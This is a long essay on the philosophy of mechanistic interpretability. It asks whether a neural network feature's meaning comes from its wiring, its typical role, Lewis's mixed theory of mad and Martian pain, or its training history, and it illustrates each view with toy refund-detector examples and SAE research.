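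Researchers normally test the condition on a chosen set of inputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, defines it as requiring the algorithm to match the network for every pair of inputs in a given dataset. So "refund request" may be a correct abstraction of h relative to one dataset but not to another. Any label simpler than the full wiring therefore seems to depend on a choice of contexts, which the wiring view was supposed to make unnecessary.

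### Too many answers

A second weakness of causal abstraction is that τ, the translation from the network's units to the algorithm's variables, can be almost anything. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that solves the same task differently. One unit, D₁, records whether the shapes match. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. No unit records whether the faces match, and D₁ has no effect on the output. But one can define B₂ as 1 when D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. The answer is yes exactly when the shapes and faces both match or both differ, so D₁ equals D₂ exactly when the faces match. With this translation the circuit counts as an implementation of the original algorithm, but the interventions it needs are strange. To set B₁ to 1, a researcher has to set D₁ to 1 and also rewrite D₂ so that it compares only the faces.

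Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be any reversible function of a layer's activity, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof relies on four further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input and be able to produce every output. The network must also have enough neurons, suitably ordered, to hold the algorithm's variables.

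In the experiments, the researchers gave Pythia language models sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model had to name the recipient. They then trained translations between the models and an algorithm that keeps track of the order of the names. With flexible non-linear translations, the match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights, which could not solve the task. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only once the model had been fully trained.

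*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports ambiguity at every stage of analysing a network's circuits and algorithms. Several circuits could reproduce the network's behaviour without error, and one circuit could have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms could also align perfectly with the same network, and one algorithm could align with several parts of it. If a feature's function is its place in the algorithm the network implements, these results seem to imply that it has many functions.

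Geiger and colleagues are not very troubled by this when the question is one of implementation. They argue that a researcher can use even a contrived translation to work out how to control the network, which is much of what a causal explanation is for. They want more from a translation when the aim is to predict behaviour on new inputs. Suppose a child who has done the task with shapes and faces now sees arrows pointing up and down. According to the algorithm, the child will succeed if the arrows set the same internal variable as the faces did. A translation fitted to shapes and faces alone gives no reason to expect that, but one that follows the way the system itself works might. Sutter and colleagues also point out that their theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn the translation from limited data, or that it would hold for new inputs.

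Later parts of a network can easily read linearly encoded information, which is a good reason to prefer linear translations but doesn't prove that they are the right ones. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, though they knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. Researchers restrict translations to linear ones because they want explanations that carry over to new contexts, not because the definition of causal abstraction requires it.

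### Two ways to believe "p or q"

Wiring seems most important when two networks behave alike for different reasons. Chalmers distinguishes active beliefs from dispositional ones, which are inactive but could become active, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. On his account, a system that believes p arguably also has a dispositional belief in "p or q" for every q, and so has infinitely many beliefs. Critics reply that this ignores how much computation it takes to infer "p or q" from p.

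Two customer-service models could both store the fact that a parcel left on Monday. The first stores only that fact. When a customer asks whether the parcel left on either Monday or Tuesday, it looks up "Monday" and applies a general circuit for the word "or". The second also stores "Monday or Tuesday" as a separate fact, perhaps learned from another source, and answers by looking that up. Both answer yes, and they may agree on every other question about the parcel. If someone then corrects the record to show that the parcel did not leave on Monday, the first model no longer has any basis for answering that it left on either day. The second still has its separate fact and can infer that the parcel left on Tuesday.

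A log that records only the belief "Monday or Tuesday" for both models would omit this difference, and so would feature labels based on ordinary questions. A researcher could find it by testing enough corrections, or by examining the weights before anyone made the correction. The example shows that someone who knows the circuit can predict behaviour in a situation they have not tested.

But if every difference in wiring is a difference in function, features in different networks can almost never share a label. Two models may detect refund requests through different words and different layers, and the label "refund request" still seems right for both. The same difficulty arises in philosophy of mind, where David Lewis imagined a Martian whose pain has different inner workings from ours.

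A defender of the wiring view can use abstraction to let different circuits share a label. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats an interpretation of a circuit as a simpler causal model whose output stays within a chosen error of the circuit's own. Every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, but two different circuits can also share a simpler interpretation, and with it a label. The two parcel models share one for ordinary questions but need different ones once corrections are included. The defender therefore has to say how much detail a label may leave out. This can't be determined from the weights, because it depends on which situations the label is meant to cover.

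### Large weights that do nothing useful

Reading the weights also requires knowing which of them matter. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, small enough to write out how strongly each token, position and latent acts on the others and on the logits. These connections, which the paper calls virtual weights, number about 331 million. In one example, the model has read most of the word ACETYLCHOLINE, up to the token "IN", and has to predict the final "E". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit instead promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text.

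The weight exists because the model has to pass information about thousands of tokens and latents through only 256 numbers, which mixes up the connections between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) had reproduced the effect in simpler networks in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They use the term "interference weights" for real connections that don't improve the model's predictions and may make them worse.

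Because size alone does not identify them, Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness, an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's predictions, averaged over about 537 million tokens of text. For a smaller number of weights, they also measured helpfulness, or how much removing the weight raises the model's loss. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and removing it slightly improved the model. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, far less than removing the smallest 70% did.

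A latent's largest weights sometimes reflect its function and sometimes mislead. One latent in the model responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote pieces of Chinese characters. Another is active mainly on line breaks in computer code. It becomes active when attention picks up signs of code, and strong negative weights from spaces and similar tokens keep it from responding to those tokens. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it responds to position, but a second input, through attention, almost exactly cancels the effect of position.

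*Circuit Insights* (2025) found something similar in a deeper model. For one feature in layer 20, the tokens with the strongest direct weights included "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to what the feature does. The feature activates when it gets strong input from an earlier feature, and the weight between the two is very large.

The wiring view can handle the last two cases, because the weights did contain the explanation and the mistake was to look at only one route. "Utions" is a harder case, because a complete account of the wiring prominently includes that connection. Dismissing it as noise requires knowing that "utions" never follows "IN", which is a fact about text. A defender could insist that every connection belongs to the function, useful or not. The account would then still cover every input, but in this tiny model it would leave hundreds of millions of connections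 to interpret. Keeping only the effective connections makes the account more readable, but which ones count then depends on the sample of text.

There is a case for keeping interference weights. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. An attacker has no reason to stick to ordinary text. Olah and colleagues think alignment work can probably ignore interference weights, but they say this claim needs serious scrutiny.

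### What the wiring is connected to

A complete account of a network's wiring describes only how its units relate to each other. In the matching task, B₂ represents a match between two faces only because its inputs represent faces. If the same circuit, with the same weights, received the results of four coin tosses, B₂ would represent that two coins had landed the same way. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents, and ask how the units between them get theirs.

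Language models offer a partial solution, since researchers know which token each input and output stands for and can work inwards from there, as Liu and Deng do. This works well for a latent that responds to Arabic script, because its content depends only on which characters are in the text. It works less well for a latent that responds to refund requests, because the words a customer uses to request a refund may also appear in a novel or a training manual. Two copies of a model, one answering customers and the other helping a novelist, have identical wiring. If the latent means "refund request" in one copy and "mention of a refund request" in the other, something besides wiring makes the difference.

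A supporter of the wiring view can accept this and claim only that wiring fixes what a feature does inside the network. This position is consistent and probably the most defensible one. It is also a smaller claim, because a label such as "refund request" is about the world outside the network, and on this version the weights alone cannot make the label correct.

### Whether features are the right units

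The wiring that Liu and Deng read may also not be the model's own. The reading and writing vectors are weights of the SAE rather than of the model, and another SAE would divide the same activations differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out more generally that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, so features understood as mechanisms are underdetermined. The ablations show that the model responds to these directions, but not that it computes with them one at a time.

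A network might sort red and blue objects into eggs and cubes. One could describe a layer of this network with two features, colour and shape, or with four, one for each kind of object. Both descriptions may perfectly predict the network's behaviour on the four kinds in its training data. They differ for a green cube, which has a shape but is not one of the four kinds. An SAE with more latents may well learn the four features, because then only one latent has to be active for each object. It could even learn a separate latent for every training example, which would explain almost nothing even though it reconstructed the activations very well.

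The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can have knowledge that it does not represent explicitly anywhere, so some of a network's knowledge may not be in any feature. For example, a chess program may always move its knights legally without containing a unit that stands for the rule, because many parts of its computation together produce legal moves. Some units may also have a clear job but represent nothing outside the network, like a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. Both cases are consistent with the view that function lies in wiring. If anything, they suggest that the circuit is more basic and that a feature with a neat label is sometimes a by-product of it.

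Researchers have begun to look for units in the weights. The method in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits a model's weights into components and describes each by the activation features it reads and writes. It learns the components and features together. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses language models to interpret single weights in networks whose training forced most weights to zero. Such networks are easier to interpret, but Turner and colleagues cite a replication in which the small circuits found in them did not always accurately reflect what the network computes.

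Interpreting weights still requires interpreting activations. As Olah noted, each weight describes how one activation affects another, so understanding a weight requires understanding both activations. The work on single weights measures their causal impact on a held-out sample of text, so it also depends on a choice of contexts.

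## The view that combines wiring with typical role

A label based on typical role can apply to two networks that are built differently, as long as each contains something that does the same job, while a label based on wiring can still apply to a feature in contexts where it doesn't do its usual job. David Lewis wanted both advantages for the word "pain", and in his 1980 essay *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* he combined two theories that philosophers usually treat as rivals.

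### The madman and the Martian

Cuts, burns and pressure usually cause pain, and pain usually distracts people, makes them groan and gives them a reason to stop whatever is hurting them. This pattern is the causal role of pain. Lewis imagined a madman whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach. It makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. Yet he is in the same physical state as other humans in pain, which philosophers conventionally call the firing of C-fibres. Lewis also imagined the opposite case, a Martian who is hurt by injuries and tries to avoid them but has no C-fibres. When he is in pain, cavities in his feet inflate.

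Lewis thought that both the madman and the Martian could be in pain. Functionalism, the theory that pain is whatever state has pain's causal role, wrongly excludes the madman. The identity theory, the theory that pain is the physical state that has this role in humans, wrongly excludes the Martian. Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* that Lewis applied functionalism to populations and the identity theory to their members. A state is pain for a population if, with few exceptions, it has the causes and effects of pain whenever a member of the population is in it. An individual is in pain if it is in the state that is pain for the appropriate population. For the madman that population is humanity, so he is in pain when his C-fibres fire, whatever causes the firing and whatever effects it has in him.

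Lewis gave four criteria for the appropriate population:

1. It is the human population, since "pain" is a human word.
2. The individual belongs to it.
3. The individual is not exceptional in it.
4. It is a natural kind, such as a species.

An ordinary human meets all four with respect to humanity. In other cases the criteria conflict, and Lewis weighed them against each other.

Lewis later extended the theory from pain to beliefs and desires, which, like features, have content. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) compares an odd person to a faulty calculator. In the Texas Instruments 58C, a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. One 58C has a defect that changes what this state does, and nobody who studied that machine alone would have a reason to interpret the state as storing the number. Lewis holds that the state still stores the number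 in the faulty machine, because it does so in 58Cs generally.

Whether someone is in pain seems to depend only on that person, but on Lewis's theory it depends partly on other people. Lewis admits this drawback and calls his view a compromise. The state itself is inside the person, and other members of the population only help to determine which mental state it is. There are also limits to how odd a madman can be. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis allows for a complete paralytic with a rich mental life and no behaviour, but he thinks that increasingly strange stories of this kind eventually stop making sense. He attributes the lack of a sharp limit to the vagueness of our words.

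### From people to features

Lewis was writing about people, Martians and calculators, so applying his theory to the features of a neural network is an extension of it. The parts correspond as follows:

| In Lewis's theory | In a neural network |
|---|---|
| A physical state, such as C-fibre firing | The activity of a feature that researchers identify by its wiring |
| The causal role of pain | The input and output role that goes with a label |
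| A population of individuals | The contexts of one network, or a set of copies of it |
| The madman | A context or copy in which the feature lacks its usual role |
| The Martian | A network in which a differently wired feature has that role |

On the combined view, wiring determines which feature is active, and the feature's typical role determines what it means. The label therefore applies even in contexts where the feature doesn't play that role. Two refund detectors with different wiring can also share a label, which was hard to justify on the wiring view. But the combined view doesn't determine what a feature means until someone has chosen the population of contexts that defines its typical role.

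### Contexts as the population

In the *Postscripts*, Lewis allows that the population an interpretation has to cover may be one person at various times, or as he might have been in other circumstances. The contexts of a single network form a similar population, since the network stays the same while its circumstances change.

In the toy network, the unit h is active at refund requests and makes the reply more polite. But in one active context in 10,000, a rare token makes h four times as large, which activates the unit u. The state "h is active" has the refund role with few exceptions, so it means "refund request" in every active context. The context with the rare token is a mad one, in which h has an extra cause and an extra effect but keeps its content.

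The combined view adds little when the population consists of contexts, because the typical-role view gives the same answer. The answer also depends on what counts as a state. If "h = 4" is a separate state, it occurs only when the token is present and always activates u, so it always has the role of "refund request with the rare token".

Lewis's criteria don't clearly settle the choice of population either. Adapted to contexts, they favour a population that researchers sampled to write the label, that includes the context in question, in which this context is not exceptional, and that forms a natural group. A context with the rare token is exceptional among all active contexts, but that population meets the other three criteria. The set of contexts that contain the token fails only because researchers didn't sample it to write the label, provided that texts that share a token form a natural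 group. Lewis could rely on biology to distinguish humanity from the set of madmen, but there is no comparable classification of texts.

### Copies as the population

A set of copies of a network is closer to what Lewis had in mind. Researchers can make copies by training the same kind of network again from a new random starting point, or by fine-tuning the original, which means training it further, usually on a narrower set of examples.

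In a network trained from a new starting point, the unit in h's position may do something unrelated, while another unit, g, detects refund requests from different words. Only its role connects g to h, so g is like the Martian's foot cavities, and "refund request" is the right label for both. A madman is harder to find among such networks, because if a unit in one of them had an odd role, we would have little reason to regard it as the same feature as h. Lewis discusses a similar possibility in a footnote, where humans differ so much in their hardware that the relevant kind might contain only one person and his possible counterparts. Applied to networks, this reasoning leads back to the contexts of a single network.

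Fine-tuned copies start from the same weights, so researchers can follow h from one copy to another, much as they could follow a hardware state from one 58C to another. Suppose that a company fine-tunes the customer-service model into 1,000 copies for different shops. In 999 of them h is unchanged. In the remaining copy, h reads x₃, which is 1 if the text contains a compliment, in place of x₁:

h = ReLU(x₃ + 3·x₂)

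| Population | What h means in the odd copy | What its activity at a compliment is |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts of the odd copy | "Compliment" | Correct |
| All 1,000 copies | "Refund request" | An error |

Lewis's verdict on the calculator supports the label "refund request". That label makes sense if the rest of the odd copy still uses h as a sign of a refund request. If every copy opens a refund form when h is active, the odd copy will open forms for customers who only wanted to say thank you, and a misfiring refund feature would explain this well. But the label is very poor for predicting when h will be active. Someone who relied on it would expect h to be active at ordinary refund requests in the odd copy, and would be wrong every time. The calculator example may also be more persuasive than it should be, because its designers intended the state to store that number, and their intention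 could explain the verdict without any appeal to what other calculators do.

It is difficult to establish that two copies of a real model share a feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) used a tool called a crosscoder to compare a base model with a copy fine-tuned for chat. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but learns from the activations of both models together, and each of its latents has one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. Researchers can then sort the latents into shared, base-only and chat-only. But a crosscoder may use a chat-only latent for a concept that the base model also represents, and use a different combination of latents for that concept in the base model.

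*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes the opposite bias. Only a limited number of latents can be active at once, and ordinary training tends to favor shared latents, so the crosscoder misses what fine-tuning changed. The paper proposes reserving some latents for the differences between the models and preventing the shared latents from accounting for them. Whether two copies appear to have the same feature therefore depends partly on the tool. Under the combined view, we need to know whether they do have the same feature before we can determine what it means.

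Choosing copies as the population also makes a feature's content depend on events elsewhere. If the company deleted the 999 ordinary copies, the odd one would no longer be exceptional, and its h would change from meaning "refund request" to meaning "compliment", although nothing inside it had changed. Critics of Lewis have made the same objection about people, arguing that on his view a madman could apparently end his pain by killing everyone who isn't mad.

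One reply is that the population includes past and merely possible members as well as present ones. In *Of Mice and Madmen*, Elliott gives three reasons for including possible people. First, a man's mental states should not change because a scientist on a remote island has cloned someone odd a dozen times. Second, there are facts about what people would believe or want in brain states that nobody has ever been in. Third, it seems possible that only one person ever felt pain and that this person was mad. Lewis was more cautious and included possible people only if this did not make the actual majority exceptional.

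With networks, possible members are easier to investigate, because the company could fine-tune another thousand copies and look at h in each. But it would have to choose the fine-tuning data, and that choice could determine which role was typical.

### The mad Martian

Lewis also wanted his theory to cover a mad Martian, whose foot cavities inflate for odd reasons and with odd effects. He thought that such a Martian would be in pain, because the appropriate population would be the Martians. Alward argues that the criteria don't support this if they carry equal weight. The table lists the criteria that each population meets:

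| Individual | Humans | Martians | Those who are mad in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Martian | 1, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | – |
| Human madman | 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 2, 3 |
| Mad Martian | 1, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 3 |

For the ordinary Martian and the madman, the population Lewis wanted to use meets three criteria and the other meets two. For the mad Martian, each population meets two, so there is no reason to favour the Martians.

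Alward considers dropping criteria 1 and 3. But if humans turned out to be an exceptional species within a larger natural group, humanity and the larger group would be equally suitable for judging even an ordinary human. He then considers keeping criteria 1 and 3 but giving them less weight than the others, and argues that this leads to a contradiction. Suppose that C-fibre firing does in most of the larger group what it does in the madman. Criterion 1 must outweigh criterion 3 if the madman is to count as a human rather than as a normal member of the larger group. But criterion 3 must outweigh criterion 1 if an intelligent robot is to be judged by other robots, because robots of its design are not a natural kind and so meet criteria 2 and 3, while humans meet 1 and 4. Alward concludes that Lewis's view may be beyond saving.

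That conclusion is too strong, because the contradiction depends on criteria 2 and 4 having equal weight. If belonging to a population matters more than its being a natural kind, the criteria give the right answer in every case so far. Weights of 2, 4, 1 and 2 for criteria 1 to 4 are enough to do this. For the mad Martian, the Martians score 6, the mad Martians 5 and the humans 4. For the madman, humanity scores 8 and the larger group 7. For the robot, robots of its design score 5 and humans 4. Giving belonging the most weight is also natural, since it would be odd to interpret someone by a population that does not include them.

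These weights still give the wrong answer for a mad robot. Other robots of its design meet only criterion 2 and score 4, while robots with the same defect also meet criterion 3 and score 5. A defective robot would therefore never count as mad. Lewis's calculator has the same problem unless a mass-produced model counts as a natural kind. If it does, 58Cs in general score at least 6 and the defective machine still stores its number. Similarly, h in the odd copy of the customer-service model can misfire only if the company's fine-tuned models form a kind rather than just a collection. They arguably do, since they all come from the same weights, but this argument becomes weaker the more each copy is trained.

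Lewis did not expect his criteria to decide every case. When they allow several populations with conflicting interpretations, he said, it is indeterminate what the person believes or wants. One may then attribute to the person only the beliefs and desires common to all the interpretations, or all those included in any of them. For the odd copy, a cautious analyst could report that h is active at certain customer messages and makes the reply more polite, without choosing between "refund request" and "compliment". Defenders of Lewis's theory, often called the mixed theory, consider this indeterminacy a strength, because in some cases it does seem indeterminate whether a creature is in pain, and the theory explains why. But this defence requires such cases to be fairly unusual.

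### The swap argument

Elliott argues that on Lewis's theory, indeterminacy would affect nearly everyone. The argument depends on a distinction between verifying a role and occupying it. A state verifies a role in an individual to the extent that it has the role's causes and effects in that individual. It occupies the role for a population if it verifies the role well enough in most members. C-fibre firing doesn't make a paralysed person wince or pull away, so it verifies the pain role poorly in that person, but it still occupies the role for humans. Similarly, h verifies the refund role fully in an ordinary context and less well in a context with the rare token, but it occupies the role for the active contexts as a whole.

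Lewis's phrase "with few exceptions" is also ambiguous. It could mean that almost everyone in pain shows all of pain's effects, or that everyone in pain shows almost all of them. Elliott thinks both are too strict and proposes that almost everyone in pain shows almost all of the effects. Elliott also requires that people in the state usually behave as the role says, and that people who behave that way are usually in the state. Someone who nearly always hides pain, but cries out after stubbing a toe, meets only the second condition. An actor who often pretends to be in pain fails the second, because they behave that way much more often than they feel pain. For a label, the two conditions mean that h should usually be active at refund requests and that most contexts in which h is active should contain one. The toy unit meets both conditions perfectly.

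Elliott introduces the problem with six mice. Each mouse has five neurons, and each neuron is of type a or type b. Mice with mostly a-type neurons behave one way, and the others behave another way. On a simple theory, mice have two mental states, A and B, each of which typically causes one of these behaviours, where "typically" allows at most one exception. The task is to decide which mice are in which state.

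| Mouse | a-type neurons | Behaviour | Obvious grouping | Swapped grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | a-like | A | A |
| 2 | 4 | a-like | A | A |
| 3 | 3 | a-like | A | B |
| 4 | 2 | b-like | B | B |
| 5 | 1 | b-like | B | B |
| 6 | 0 | b-like | B | A |

The swapped grouping has one exception in each state, which the rule allows. Mouse 3 could therefore be a typical mouse in state A or an odd one in state B. Other swaps make the other mice ambiguous in the same way, so the theory does not determine any mouse's state.

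The swaps are even easier in a large population. Suppose state P occupies the pain role for humans, and Lennie is in P but George is not. Define P′ as a state exactly like P, except that George counts as being in it and Lennie does not. Each state has so many people in it that this swap doesn't affect what is typical, just as swapping two residents of New York and Los Angeles would barely change the average height in either city. P′ therefore occupies the pain role as well as P does. If pain is P, Lennie is in pain and George isn't, but if pain is P′, the reverse is true. Nothing in Lewis's theory favours P over P′. Elliott repeats the argument for any two people and any mental state, and concludes that almost any coherent description of anyone's mind would be as correct as any other. He takes this as a reason to refine Lewis's theory, not to reject it.

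The same argument applies to contexts. Suppose h is active in 50,000 contexts in a corpus, five of which contain the rare token. Let c be one of those five, and let d be a question about opening hours, where h is inactive. Let G be the set of contexts in which h is active, with c removed and d added. G has 50,000 members, of which 49,999 contain a refund request, and it includes 49,999 of the 50,000 refund requests in the corpus. If "few exceptions" allows one in a thousand, membership in G occupies the refund role, and so does the activity of h. If membership in G determines what the network represents, the network represents a refund request in d, which contains none, and fails to represent the one in c.

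This argument doesn't depend on the rare token, because c could have been a plain refund request. Rarity matters only if the refund role is more specific and includes adding one unit of politeness and leaving u at zero. The five contexts with the token are then exceptions, and a state that excluded all five would fit the role better than "h is active" does. The state "h is between 0 and 2" excludes exactly those five, and unlike G, it can be defined without listing contexts.

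### Natural states

Preferring the interpretation with the fewest exceptions would prevent the swaps, and it gives the right answer for the mice, since the obvious grouping has no exceptions. Elliott rejects this remedy because it makes madness impossible. If Karl is in the state that is usually a desire for fame but does not behave accordingly, one can always define a slightly different state that excludes him and fits the role better. Each person's mind would then depend only on that person's own behaviour, and Lewis's population would be irrelevant. The same remedy would prevent features from ever being wrong. When the cat feature responds to a fox in bad light, it would be in a different state, and that state would not be an error.

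A more promising remedy is to prefer natural states. Lewis distinguished natural properties, whose instances resemble each other in some intrinsic respect, from arbitrary lists such as being a club or a tub. Having mostly a-type neurons is fairly natural, while the swapped grouping of the mice is an arbitrary list. Lewis had used naturalness to limit what people can believe and desire. Elliott points out that choosing between physical states would be a new use for it.

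Interpretability researchers already restrict the states they consider. Sutter and colleagues describe three hypotheses, in which a network keeps information in individual neurons, in linear subspaces of its activations, or in arbitrary non-linear ones. Each hypothesis can serve as a standard for which states are natural. Without any restriction, almost any algorithm fits almost any network. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made a similar argument about physical systems by grouping their states freely.

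Researchers can also test naturalness in a network by checking what its later parts respond to, which would be hard to do in a brain. In the toy network, the politeness output and u both respond to the size of h. Neither responds to membership of G, which depends on the identity of two particular texts, so the test rules out arbitrary swaps such as G. But it does not rule out "h is between 0 and 2", because u starts to respond exactly when h exceeds 2. The test therefore leaves open whether the rare contexts belong with the ordinary refund requests.

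One difficulty Elliott sees with the remedy is that people may not share natural states with the same roles. After an injury, a brain region that normally processes one sense can start processing another, and a strict preference for natural states might imply that the patient does not really see. Networks could pose the same problem if they represent one concept through different combinations of latents in different contexts. Elliott suggests looking for the best balance between using natural states and keeping exceptions few. Sutter and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between the simplicity and accuracy of translations from networks to algorithms, and find no principled way to balance them once non-linear translations are allowed.

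The other difficulty is explaining what makes a state natural. If that depends on which descriptions people find simple, then what a creature feels would depend partly on someone else's taste. An objective standard would avoid this, but Elliott doubts that anyone can produce one that is precise enough.

One possible standard for SAE latents is whether the same latent reappears when researchers retrain the SAE on the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights of an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B and found that 30% of the latents were shared between runs. They conclude that SAE latents are a useful way of dividing up activations but not a complete list of what the model uses. The result depends heavily on the size of the SAE. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026)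 reports matches across runs for 91.8% of latents in an SAE with 512 latents, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768.

The latents that reappear also seem to matter more. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to appear again in a new SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most of them responded to rare surface forms. But they were not just noise, because different SAEs could find the same small subspace of the activations and divide it into different latents.

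This is a step towards an objective standard, since it does not depend on which labels people find simple. It may also favour common contents over rare ones, because latents for rare surface forms are the least likely to reappear. But this preference may come partly from the SAE rather than the network. h would respond to the rare token in the same way whether or not any SAE gave that token its own latent.

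Elliott briefly mentions another option, which is to define roles by function instead of statistics. A state would then occupy a role because its function is to play that role, not because it usually does. A defective state could keep its function no matter how many others shared the defect, but something other than frequency would have to give it that function.

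## The view that training history or intended use sets the function

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, and it would even if most hearts had stopped, so the function can't come from what hearts usually do. On the dominant view in philosophy of biology, it comes from the past: earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive, and that is why animals have hearts today. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise doesn't help explain why there are hearts, so it is only a by-product. For things that people make, such as a computer's trackpad, function may also come from what the makers or users want the thing to do.

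A feature could get its function from the training that produced it or from the people who rely on the network. In both cases, a label could be right even in a context where the feature fails to do its job, and nobody would need Lewis's criteria for choosing a population.

### The frog and the fly

A frog darts its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Some state in its brain triggers the dart, and philosophers have long argued about what that state represents. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that answer such questions by appealing to functions. On the standard version, a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. If a brain state helped ancestral frogs reproduce because it carried information about flies, the same state represents flies in frogs today. A frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving thing that is not a fly has misrepresented it as a fly.

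The theory also gives a new reason to count a cat feature's response to a fox as an error, rather than as a sign that the feature means "cat or fox". Philosophers call the challenge of ruling out the "cat or fox" reading the disjunction problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. The typical-role view treats the fox as an exception, which works only while errors are rare.

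A signal can work well even if it is often wrong. When a beaver senses danger, it splashes its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Suppose that a beaver loses 1 unit of energy by diving and 100 by failing to dive when a predator is near. Diving is then better on average whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. If 19 out of 20 splashes are false alarms, a beaver that stays put loses 5 units on average and one that dives loses 1, so natural selection will favour beavers that dive. Someone who labelled the splash from a random sample might well choose "falling branch". According to teleosemantics, the right label is "danger", because the few splashes that coincided with danger explain why beavers respond to splashes at all. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) makes the same point about predator detectors, which should produce many false alarms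 rather than one fatal miss.

However, a history of selection does not always single out one content. The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed ocean bacteria containing tiny magnets that pull them along the Earth's magnetic field, down into the low-oxygen sediment where they can live. A person with a bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The magnets are then in error if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Both functions fit the history, because the magnets helped the bacteria by indicating where oxygen was low, and did so by indicating the direction of the field.

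Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, explains what a representation means by looking at whatever uses it. The frog's prey-catching system fed ancestral frogs only when the signal coincided with food, so on her theory the signal means "frog food", rather than "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing". In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau applies the idea to monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call is true when the response to it helps the monkeys survive, so the first means that there is a leopard, the second an eagle and the third a snake.

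### Training as selection

A network has no ancestors, but training repeatedly adjusts its weights to improve its results. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* applies this to interpretability with the example of a direction in an image model's activation space that is active for horses, and also for a cow at night. A researcher who compares its activity with the images will think it has two meanings. But if training optimised it to be active when a horse is present, it means only "horse" and is wrong when it responds to the cow. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to find out what training optimised the feature for, as well as what it does now.

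One reader of the dialogue objected that the difference lies in the predictions that follow. If an observer confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, and it reveals a cow, the observer was wrong. If the observer expects brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" is the right label. This is a good test that requires no history, but it assumes we already know what the predictions are about. That assumption is fair for a language model's next-token predictions but harder to justify for predictions inside the network.

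Coelho Mollo and Millière apply teleosemantics to language models in detail. They argue that a feature represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing, training selected it for carrying that information, and the model uses it accordingly. They consider the first condition easy to meet. The information reaches the model through human writers, but most people also know about enriched uranium only from what others have told them.

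Their clearest case for the second condition is training on human preferences. Suppose judges choose the more truthful of two answers, and training then makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Features that help the model give true answers will tend to survive this process because they carry information about the world, and so they acquire the function of carrying it. When such a feature later leads the model to give a false answer, the feature has misrepresented something.

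*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), by Goldstein and Levinstein, discusses the common objection that a model trained only to predict text cannot represent the world because nobody trained it to do so. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively reply that prediction itself may select for features that track the world. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so tracking the situation can be more efficient than memorising the descriptions. Their best example is the Othello network, which was trained only on lists of moves and learned to track the board. They expect this to happen only in limited domains, since most text does not follow rules as strict as those of a board game.

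The stage of training can change which answers count as errors. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków and that few people know. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams proposes to determine the task by identifying which results stabilised the model's behaviour. Training on text prediction penalises improbable answers, whereas training on human preferences can penalise false ones.

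Even a model whose task is to predict text could use true geography as an intermediate step. Williams describes a way to test whether it does. Writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. A researcher could shift a model's activations towards the true pairs of countries and capitals, or towards the pairs that most often occur together, and see which shift improves its performance more. Better performance means giving higher probability to the words people write if the model has only learned to predict text, and giving more true answers if it was trained to be truthful.

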